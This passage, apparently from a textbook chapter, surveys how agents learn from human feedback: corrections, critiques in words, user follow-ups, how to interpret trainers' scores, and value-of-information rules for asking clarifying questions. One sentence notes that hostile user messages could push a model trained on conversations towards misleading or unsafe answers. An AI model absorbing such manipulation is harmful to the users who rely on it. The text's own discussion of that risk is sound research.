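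The corrections stopped helping when the robot's behaviour needed a large change. In a new building with doorways and narrow passages, its success rate was 68 per cent without corrections. It fell to 65 per cent when corrections could turn the robot by up to 60 degrees, and to 61 per cent when they could turn it by any amount, while collisions rose from 4 to 21 per cent. A planning program that applied correct adjustments of any size reached 93 per cent, so better directions existed, but the network could not infer them from the trainer's corrections.

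The method handled smaller changes well. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance readings by 15 degrees, its success rate dropped from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 corrections raised it to 82. With another 500, the robot learned to pass obstacles on a chosen side 96 per cent of the time, up from 48, without reducing its success rate.

### Critiques in words

A written critique can locate a mistake, correct it and explain it, but the agent has to understand it. Language models can often improve an answer after reading a critique of it. Getting them to answer well the first time, without a critique, is harder.

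Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems in four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem, dividing its work into steps.
2. A larger model, which has a reference solution, acts as the critic. It copies the correct steps word for word and rewrites the wrong ones, staying as close as possible to the original attempt.
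3. A copy of the small model from before training reads the problem and the critique. It then calculates how likely each word of the original attempt is, given what it has read.
4. Training moves the model's own probabilities, without the critique, towards those of the copy.

This has roughly the effect of giving each word its own advantage:

A = log P(word | problem, critique, earlier words) − log P(word | problem, earlier words)

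Suppose a language model describes its walk through the corridor as "right, right, left, right, right", and a critique corrects the third move to "right". If reading the critique lowers the model's probability of "left" as the third word from 0.5 to 0.1, that word gets an advantage of −1.6. If it raises the probability of the first "right" from 0.5 to 0.8, that word gets +0.5. The agent therefore gets separate feedback on every step without anyone having to score the steps.

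Kara and Ersoy compared these critiques with two other training signals on the same 282 problems. One was a "right" or "wrong" label for each final answer, used with GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several attempts at a problem and gives every word in an attempt the same advantage. The other was the reference solution, which the copy of the model read instead of the critique. They tested each model 12 times on 30 new problems.

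| Training signal | Correct answers | Problems where the most common answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

The 16-percentage-point gain over plain scores probably overstates the difference. Kara and Ersoy picked the best moment in each training run using the same 30 test problems, and at the end of training the lead over GRPO was only about 8 points. The critic also passed on knowledge that a score doesn't contain. The comparison with the reference solution tests the critique's form better, since both signals draw on a correct solution, but here the lead is only four problems out of 30 in the last column.

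The reference solution worked less well because it differed from the model's attempt in wording and approach. The copy of the model therefore gave lower probabilities to nearly every word, even in entirely correct attempts. The critiques could cause the same problem. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" instead of copying the step, the probabilities of that step's words fell, so the agent was learning to avoid steps the critic had approved.

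Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a second attempt after reading the critique, and train it to produce that attempt on its first try. Each second attempt's weight in training is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If 25 per cent of first attempts succeed and all second attempts do, each second attempt has a weight of 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts instead would make every weight 0, and the model would learn nothing from critiques that always worked.

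This method and another, in which the model learns to predict the critique, did better than GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. Simply rewarding both attempts improved the second but barely changed the first, so the model had learned to use critiques but still depended on them.

### Learning from what users say next

The critics in these experiments were usually programs, but people who use language models also write critiques without being asked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word-by-word advantage, with the user's next message in place of the critique. In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted one word. The complaint lowers the probability of the unnecessary words.

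They trained four models on 14,000 real conversations that a filter had selected for signs of feedback. One model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on a test of following instructions. When trained on unfiltered conversations, the same model improved less on both tests and became slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions. A smaller model gained 8 points in helpfulness but lost about a point on the difficult questions.

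These results show that the messages contain useful information, but they don't show that words work better than scores, because nobody had scored the same conversations. As a check, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate the answers in the conversations. Its helpfulness score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent, so the improvement must have come from the users' reactions.

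Many follow-up messages aren't feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the change of subject. A hostile message is more dangerous, because the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model towards misleading or unsafe answers.

The method also depends on how well the model understands the critiques. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced this form of training, found that larger models gained more from it and that weaker models could do worse than with GRPO. A designer can test this with little compute before training by giving the model some critiques and checking whether its second attempts improve.

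### Is a richer critique worth the effort?

Metz and colleagues distinguish how informative feedback is from how easy it is to give. A fair comparison would therefore measure information per minute of the trainer's time. No study here timed the same people giving both scores and critiques, but some report enough to estimate an upper limit.

| Trainers | Feedback | Per minute | Most bits per item | Most bits per minute |
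|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arumugam and colleagues (Deep COACH) | Good or bad | Up to 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Schiavi and colleagues | Clockwise, anticlockwise or already right | 12.5 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Judah and colleagues | Good or bad, for one of ten actions | 0.6 to 1.9 | 4.3 | 2 to 8 |

The second row comes from a session in which Schiavi and colleagues themselves gave 500 corrections in under 40 minutes. The last row includes the time people spent waiting for the agent to practise, so Judah and colleagues' trainers gave the least information per minute. Even so, a few dozen of their marks improved the agent more than hundreds of practice battles did.

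Part of CueLearner's advantage is that a direction carries more information than a good-or-bad label. In billiards, a shot counted as good only if it was within 5 degrees of the right direction. About 97 per cent of random shots are therefore bad, and because the label is nearly always the same, it carries only about 0.18 bits. A direction carries about 1.2 bits, or six times as much, which is close to the fivefold saving in labels. For the walking robot, the tolerance was 20 degrees and the same calculation gives a ratio of about three, but the saving was almost tenfold, so the direction must also have been easier for the network to apply to new situations.

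People's corrections are less dependable than the simulated ones used in most of these experiments. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people who could take control of a simulated robot arm while it was learning. The participants tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while rather than at a particularly bad action, so the moment of the takeover doesn't show which step was wrong. Their corrections were also worse than demonstrations of the whole task, and sometimes followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

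Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion. The robot gets a bonus for actions the person took, but doesn't pass the bonus back to the steps before the person took over. Otherwise it would learn to value the mistakes that made the person step in. In simulation and on real robots, this raised success by 10 to 50 per cent over comparison methods.

A designer who collects critiques should also check that the agent uses their content. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) describes a suitable control for robots, which replaces the verbal labels with numerical rewards and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. If the agent learns just as well from the numbers, the words are adding nothing. A simpler test is to swap the critiques between runs. An agent that improves just as much with critiques of another run's mistakes is ignoring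 their content. If its performance falls when the critiques have not been swapped, the designer should look for corrections that arrive too late and for praise that makes the praised step less likely.

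## Finding out which interpretation fits the trainers at hand

A designer rarely knows in advance whether a trainer's +1 means "correct move", "better than usual" or something else. But each interpretation predicts different feedback, so the designer can test them with the people who will train the agent. The designer can first run a short scripted session, then compare the recorded scores statistically, and finally do a real training run for each interpretation that still looks plausible.

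### Probing the trainer with a scripted agent

The agent doesn't learn during the scripted session. The designer chooses every move beforehand, so the trainer's reactions can't change what the agent does next.

The first probe, like MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with virtual dogs, has the agent make the same move at different levels of skill. In the corridor, the agent wanders for a few runs, walks almost straight to the house for a few more, and then wanders again. The designer compares the trainer's scores for stepping from C into the house across the three phases. Steady scores suggest a fixed standard, as TAMER and Advise assume. Scores that fall while the agent is skilled and recover when it wanders again suggest that the trainer compares each move with recent behaviour, as COACH assumes. The final phase helps because scores that fall and never recover may only mean that the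 trainer is bored.

In the second probe, the agent moves from C to B and back, and the designer adds up the trainer's scores. A positive total, like the +0.5 from the corridor's usual trainer, indicates a positive reward cycle. If the scores were true advantages, the total would be negative, even from a trainer who uses a smaller scale.

The third probe tests what the trainer's silence means. Suppose the script contains 20 correct moves and 10 wrong ones, and the trainer says nothing after 14 of the correct moves and 1 of the wrong ones. Silence is then seven times as likely after a correct move (70 per cent against 10), so the agent can treat it as mild approval. If the two rates are similar, the agent should ignore silence. The designer should count silences separately in the clumsy and skilled phases, because some trainers stop praising moves that the agent has mastered.

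### Comparing models on ten scores

The probes reveal patterns, and a model comparison measures how strongly the scores favour one explanation. Suppose a trainer scores ten moves on a slider from −1 to +1 while the agent's probability of stepping right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The scores below are invented, and the advantages are calculated from the agent's policy at each move.

| Score number | Probability of stepping right | Move | Advantage | Trainer's score |
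|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Right at B | +3 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Left at C | −5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Right at C | +5 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Right at B | +0.78 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | Left at C | −2.78 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.75 | Right at C | +0.93 | +0.4 |
| 7 | 0.9 | Right at B | +0.23 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | Left at C | −2.23 | −0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | Right at C | +0.25 | +0.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | Right at B | +0.23 | +0.1 |

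The designer fits each model to the first six scores and uses it to predict the last four. Testing on new scores prevents a model from looking better just because it has more adjustable numbers. The third model below allows for a trainer who judges by advantage but adds some encouragement to every score.

| Model | Fitted rule (rounded) | Predictions for scores 7 to 10 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
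| Fixed approval | Average earlier score for the same move | 0.65, −0.55, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.548 |
| Advantage | 0.19 × advantage | 0.04, −0.42, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.194 |
| Advantage plus encouragement | 0.21 + 0.18 × advantage | 0.25, −0.20, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.085 |

If the trainer's random errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last four scores are more probable under one model than under another by a factor of

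e^((E₁ − E₂) / 2σ²)

where E₁ is the worse model's sum of squared errors and E₂ is the better one's. With σ = 0.2, the advantage model makes the scores about 80 times as probable as fixed approval does. Adding encouragement makes them another 4 times as probable. The first result is fairly strong evidence against a fixed standard, but the second could easily change with a few more scores.

These factors depend heavily on σ. If σ were 0.4, the factor of 80 would shrink to 3. The designer can estimate σ by showing the trainer the same clip twice within a few minutes. Boredom could also explain the weaker praise, because all four test scores came at the end, when the agent was most skilled. The second clumsy phase of the script would help rule this out.

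The comparison cannot distinguish reward from approval because both interpretations predict a fixed score for each move. They differ in what the agent should do with the score, so the designer needs the loop probe and a training run to choose between them.

### Writing any feedback as a choice

The same comparison works for other kinds of feedback if each model gives a probability for what the trainer did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a general way to calculate this probability. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and link each option to a behaviour of the agent. The probability of choosing option c is

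P(c) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all options c′. As in Ghosal and colleagues' work, a higher rationality coefficient β means fewer mistakes.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every walk the person could have shown | The walk itself |
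| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Good or bad | +1 or −1 | What the agent did, or what the person expected it to do |

The last row reflects earlier findings that people reward and punish an agent relative to their expectations. The probability of praise is then

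P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(actual) − r(expected)))

Suppose the agent in the corridor makes one detour and so takes three steps from C to the house. With β = 1, the probability of praise is 95 per cent if the trainer expects the random walker's average of six steps, but 12 per cent if the trainer expects the agent to walk straight in. Which interpretation fits therefore depends partly on what the trainer expects. Feedback is much like an advantage when the trainer expects the agent's usual behaviour, and closer to regret when the trainer expects the best possible behaviour.

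When an agent exactly meets expectations, the formula gives praise and punishment a probability of 50 per cent each. A real trainer would probably say nothing, but the formula doesn't include silence as an option.

Researchers still use this framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to several kinds of feedback collected in different environments.

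### When the assumed options or reliability are wrong

The agent sees what the person chose but usually has to guess what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

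They measured the damage in simulated grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The simulated person demonstrated the best walk available to them, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set of walks. In the typical case, this error didn't affect the robot's performance. The worst results came when each set contained walks that the other lacked and the best walk was only in the robot's set. The average loss was then 2.06 points, compared with at most 0.23 for the other kinds of error, and the largest loss was 24.7.

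In one of these bad cases, the person had only two poor walks to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because the worst case is less likely when the set includes everything the person considered. A large set isn't entirely safe, since the peanut robot's mistake was to assume too many options. If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the robot can at least detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. A similar error occurs when an agent assumes that a trainer is choosing between +1 and −1, but the trainer is choosing between praise and silence.

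The agent can also overestimate how reliable the person is. Suppose a trainer accidentally picks the three-step walk from C to the house over the one-step walk. The agent compares the true reward of −1 per step with an alternative reward of 0 everywhere, under which the trainer would pick either walk with probability ½.

| Assumed β | Probability of the slip under the true reward | Correct choices needed to outweigh it |
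|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 11 |

This is why Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low estimate when the true value is unknown. They also tested whether fitting β to each kind of feedback helps when the feedback comes from real people. Seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known reward functions, and the researchers used four of these to estimate β before learning the fifth. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

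Fitting a single coefficient cannot correct for every bias. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

### Testing the agent after the trainer leaves

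A model can predict scores well and still produce a poor agent, so the last stage is to train one agent with each remaining interpretation. Each trainer should train every version, with the order varied between trainers. Recorded scores can't replace these live sessions, because people adjust their scoring to the agent they are training, as Knox and Stone's maze trainers did.

After training, the designer turns off learning and measures the agent's success without the trainer, from several starting points, including some the trainer never saw. In the corridor, this means counting the steps to the house from A, B and C. If the trainer were still present, a last-minute punishment could make an agent enter the house when it would otherwise turn back at the door.

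Trainers' own impressions are not a good substitute for this measurement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied 280 people who corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections so far. In a control group that received every update automatically, 65 per cent of the updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards.

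The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep, knowing that an update could make the agent worse. One group saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, and another group saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the first group chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, while the second group did so 73 per cent of the time.

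The first group nevertheless rated its demonstrations higher for showing how feedback had changed the agent. A replay of the corrected situation shows that the agent has responded, but not whether it has become worse elsewhere. Finding the most revealing board required the true scores. A designer without them could look for situations in which the two policies choose different actions.

### What fifty people's scores look like

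Trainers differ so much that a trial with only a few of them can mislead. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in *GUIDE* that most earlier studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. They recruited 50 adults with no prior training in the tasks or algorithms. Each person rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale, without clicking. The same laboratory reused the recordings from this study in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025).

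| Task | What the agent must do | Assumed delay of the scores | Feedback per person in Pref-GUIDE | Further training without the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Knock down pins with ten rolls | 2 seconds | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Find Treasure | Search a partly hidden maze | 1 second | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Hide-and-Seek | Catch a fleeing opponent in a maze | 1 second | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |

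GUIDE adds the trainer's score, between −1 and +1, to the task reward and maximises the total with a discount factor of 0.99. This is the literal reward interpretation, with a discount factor at which many agents have become stuck in loops. GUIDE's tasks probably prevented this problem. In the two mazes, every step subtracts 1 point, so a loop cannot earn a positive total even with constant praise, and a game of Bowling ends after ten rolls whatever the agent does.

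In the maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback. GUIDE also clearly beat a modernised Deep TAMER, but this doesn't show that reward is the better interpretation, because the two agents learned from different information. Deep TAMER learned from occasional positive or negative comments and ignored the task reward, while GUIDE used the task reward and a human score at every step. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

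Before the sessions, Zhang and colleagues gave the trainers six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 trainers who scored highest trained better agents than the group as a whole.

*Pref-GUIDE* examined whether each person's scores were consistent. It used an image-recognition network to find moments that looked alike but were at least 100 time steps apart. The same person sometimes gave nearly identical moments very different scores. One explanation is that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Lapses of attention could also explain the difference, as could different events leading up to each moment.

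The success of short time windows supports the idea that trainers' standards drift. *Pref-GUIDE* turns ten consecutive scores, covering 5 seconds, into 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records no preference. Agents did worse when the comparisons could span the whole session. Purely random errors would spoil a comparison just as much within 5 seconds as across 10 minutes, so at least some of the inconsistency must build up over time.

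Agents trained on these comparisons outperformed GUIDE in all three tasks when the feedback came from the 15 people who did best on the tests. With feedback from all 50, they fell slightly behind GUIDE in Find Treasure. *Pref-GUIDE* then trained a separate reward model for each person, had all 50 models vote on every comparison, and trained a new reward model on the share of votes for each side. This gave the best results overall, and in both mazes the agents beat those trained with a detailed reward written by experts.

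In Bowling, combining everyone's data in one model worked better than voting. It worked worse in the mazes, where people's scores for similar behaviour conflicted more. Voting therefore seems useful when people share a goal but score differently. It would be a poor choice for an agent that should adapt to one person's wishes, because the majority would outvote that person.

A designer can check for drift by comparing the scores a trainer gave to similar moments early and late in a session. If the later scores are usually lower, the trainer has probably become stricter, and short windows or an advantage model should help. If the later scores are higher about as often as lower, the problem looks more like noise, and more feedback or trainers should help.

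### Why eight raters looked more consistent

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. Eight people rated video clips of two simulated robots: an arm that reaches for a target and a single leg that hops forward. Each chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12.

The R4 method assumes that a clip with a higher rating contains more reward. It takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by the total reward it currently predicts, and adjusts its predictions until the ranking matches the ratings. It doesn't require a measure of how much better a "7" is than a "6". Agents trained on 100 ratings from one person did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings computed directly from the true reward.

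This doesn't contradict *Pref-GUIDE*, because the two studies asked people for different things:

- R4's raters watched recordings, which they could replay or skip. GUIDE's trainers had to judge a moving agent in real time.
- The clips didn't respond to the ratings, so raters had less reason to raise their standards than trainers who watched an agent learn from them.
- The instructions described which behaviour was better. For the hopping robot, for example, several hops in a row were better than one, and one was better than falling over.
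- A rating covered up to 200 steps, so brief changes in quality mattered less.

The studies also measured different things. *Pref-GUIDE* looked at individual scores, while the small gap in Kharyal and colleagues' study was measured on the finished agents. People in that study also rated inconsistently, often giving different ratings to clips with similar returns, but R4 can tolerate such errors as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Seven of the eight raters had a background in computing, so other people might produce a larger gap.

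### Why simulated trainers mislead

Experiments often use programs in place of human trainers because programs are cheap and give repeatable results. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms on anyone but themselves.

Simulated trainers usually follow the assumption that the experiment should be testing. R4 assumes that better ratings mean higher returns, and its simulated ratings are the true returns divided into levels. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, assume that a person's score for a whole run follows a softmax formula with fixed weights. They prove that, under this assumption, their agent's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, and they support this with simulations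 in grid worlds. Such experiments can show that an algorithm works if the assumption is true, but not whether people behave that way.

Adding mistakes to the simulation solves only part of the problem. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) tests simulated trainers who make random errors, pay less attention to the end of a clip, or mostly forget its beginning. This helps measure how much error a method can tolerate, and performance dropped sharply once more than half of the feedback was wrong. But all of these trainers base their feedback on the true reward. None raises its standards as the agent improves or praises a loop that the true reward would penalise.

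Teegavarapu and colleagues compared common simulation models with their recordings of real corrections, which covered 24 runs and about 200,000 time steps. The models misrepresented both the timing and the quality of the corrections. The researchers warn that design choices based on those models may not carry over to real users.

Simulations are more informative when the feedback breaks the algorithm's assumption, as when MacGlashan and colleagues gave each algorithm feedback meant for the others. A designer can add a simulated trainer for each pattern the probes revealed, such as praise that fades or silence that means approval. If one algorithm does reasonably well with all of them, it is a sensible choice for the first session with a real person.

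## Deciding whether to ask or to act

An agent that only waits for comments may stay unsure about something the trainer could have cleared up quickly. Asking settles it sooner, but takes some of the trainer's time and perhaps tries their patience.

Suppose someone replaces the wall to the left of A with a second house. The agent stands at B, and the trainer says "go to the house". Based on earlier runs, the agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the trainer means the house on the right. It can set off to the right or stop and ask "Which one?"

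### How people took to a robot that asks

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. One concept was "house", defined as a pink triangle on top of a square. To teach it, a person placed one paper shape above another and told Simon whether the pair made a house. The 24 paper shapes could form 552 different pairs, and the person had to show Simon enough of them to identify the rule.

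Each person taught four concepts in four sessions. In the first session, Simon only listened. In the other three, it could request a particular pair:

- after every example
- only after an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80 per cent of the possible pairs would teach it nothing
- only when the person said "do you have any questions?"

When Simon only listened, just six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. They also overestimated how much Simon had learned, which encourages people to stop too early. With all three kinds of asking, Simon learned more accurately from fewer examples. Asking didn't save time, because people underestimated Simon and kept teaching after it had learned the concept.

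People enjoyed teaching more when Simon asked questions, and they rated the robot as more intelligent. They disagreed about the session in which it asked questions constantly. One person found it easy "because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or thought they had only a minor part in the teaching. When they had to choose between the other two ways of asking, two thirds preferred to invite the questions. The rest preferred to let Simon decide when to ask, which took less effort.

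People could decline Simon's questions, and they answered a larger share when it asked constantly than when it asked less often, which was the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. One likely reason for the result is that Simon could request a change to only one shape at a time, so some requests were only steps towards a useful pair. These uninformative requests made up more of the total when Simon asked less often, and people often noticed and declined them. People who had led a session from the start may also have been reluctant to hand over control later.

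Practice or an easier concept may explain part of the improvement from listening to asking, because everyone taught the listening robot first and each kind of session always had its own concept.

### A goal that only one side knows

A designer could simply reward an agent for asking questions, but there is a way to make asking worthwhile without such a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game for two players, a person and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward:

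R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The robot's reward depends on the state s, the person's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a quantity θ representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Praise itself earns the robot no reward, but it can help the robot learn what the person wants.

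In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Ninety of either item are worth 45 on average, so without more information the robot should make 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total whatever θ is. If the robot first asks which item the person values more, it can make 90 of that item, which are worth 0.75 each on average, or 67.5 in total. The robot should therefore ask if the question costs less than 17.5.

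The person has a reason to teach, too. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the person makes two items before the robot's turn. Two paperclips are worth the most, at 1.04, but the robot would infer from them that the person wants paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, a robot that understands why makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as if the robot weren't there is not always the best way to teach it.

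Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages language models from replying with a question, because people rate one reply at a time.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to play an assistance game in Minecraft, in which it helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The plan could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. A simulated builder completed 71 per cent of the house in 200 actions when working alone, and 80 per cent in 158 actions with the assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant.

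This assistant could not ask questions in words. It learned from watching the builder and from corrections. Once, when it built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant broke the rest. An agent unsure of its goal has a reason to seek information, but acting and waiting for a correction may take less effort than asking.

Assistance games are hard to solve, and the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) provides the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the person's actions. Most practical systems use a simpler calculation and plan only one question ahead.

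### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain in later results from knowing the answer to a question. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models. Let b(θ) be the probability that the person wants θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if they do. An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest expected value:

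V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If the agent asks question q and hears answer y, its probabilities change to b_y. The value of the question is the average result after hearing the answer, minus the result of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent finds the most valuable question and asks it if its value outweighs the burden of asking. Otherwise it acts. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) used the same principle to decide when a robot should stop asking people for preference comparisons.

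In the corridor with two houses, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the intended house, 0 for reaching the other, and a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question. Going right without asking has an expected value of 0.6. A truthful answer raises that to 1, so the question is worth 0.4. After the penalty, asking yields 0.9, which is more than 0.6, so the agent should ask.

That changes if the trainer can correct a wrong choice. Suppose the trainer saying "the other one" and the agent walking back together reduce the reward by 0.2. The agent is right 60 per cent of the time and earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0.8, so acting first earns 0.92 on average. If entering the wrong house also sets off an alarm that reduces the reward by another 0.5, a wrong choice earns only 0.3 and acting first earns 0.72 on average, so asking is again the better choice.

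All three cases follow one rule. If p is the probability of the best guess, m is the total cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) m > c

| If the agent picks the wrong house | Cost of a wrong guess | Acting first | Asking first | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is final | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 90% |
| The trainer can correct it | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 50% |
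| The trainer can correct it, but it does damage | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 86% |

With two houses, the agent's confidence in its best guess is always at least 50 per cent, so in the second case it should never ask. At 60 per cent confidence, damage of just over 0.05 would make asking the better choice.

Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. The last column shows why a designer would have to reset that level for each task. Dong and colleagues tested a method based on the value of information against such thresholds and against agents that asked a fixed number of questions. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as guessing the right animal. Without any tuning, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for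 asking, although someone still had to set that penalty and the value of success.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes an agent for situations where damage could be irreversible. The agent starts on a plan while still unsure of the goal, and pauses for more information only when its next action would rule out other goals the person might have. For example, it could walk up to the right-hand house and wait at the door.

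The calculation above also assumes that the trainer always answers correctly. If the trainer is correct 80 per cent of the time, asking yields 0.7, which still beats 0.6. At 60 per cent, the question is worthless because an answer of "left" would only make the two houses equally likely, so the agent might as well go right whatever the trainer says.

### How REVOIR estimates these numbers

In practice, nobody gives the agent a list of possible intents with probabilities. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that uses a language model to estimate them. Each time it is the agent's turn, REVOIR goes through four steps:

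1. It lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts several questions. For each one, it imagines the reply of a user with each possible intent, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good its next action would be. The average, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
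3. It estimates how well its best current action would suit each possible intent. If the user can correct mistakes, it adds the expected value of a second attempt after a correction, minus the cost of that correction.
4. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting. Otherwise, it acts.

In the third step, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent. In the corridor, that chance would be 0.4.

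The researchers tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions. REVOIR also asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

In these runs, REVOIR was given examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 50 to 52 per cent, about the same as an agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. The examples therefore explain much of the higher satisfaction but aren't needed to reduce the number of questions.

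A second test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. When REVOIR's answer was final, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation with the most generous word limits. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. An agent that kept asking until it was sure enough asked more questions when corrections were possible, 9.9 instead of 3.9.

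Ordinary agents didn't learn to make this trade-off when they reasoned for longer. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini above "low", it asked very few questions, and other models showed a similar trend. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to one interpretation of the question.

When told to answer at once, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several possible meanings instead of choosing one, for example by listing the Santas from four versions of the film. When the model used some reasoning, these answers scored higher than those of any agent that asked questions, including REVOIR. However, the scoring didn't penalise length, and this approach doesn't work when an agent can take only one action, as at B, where it can't enter both houses.

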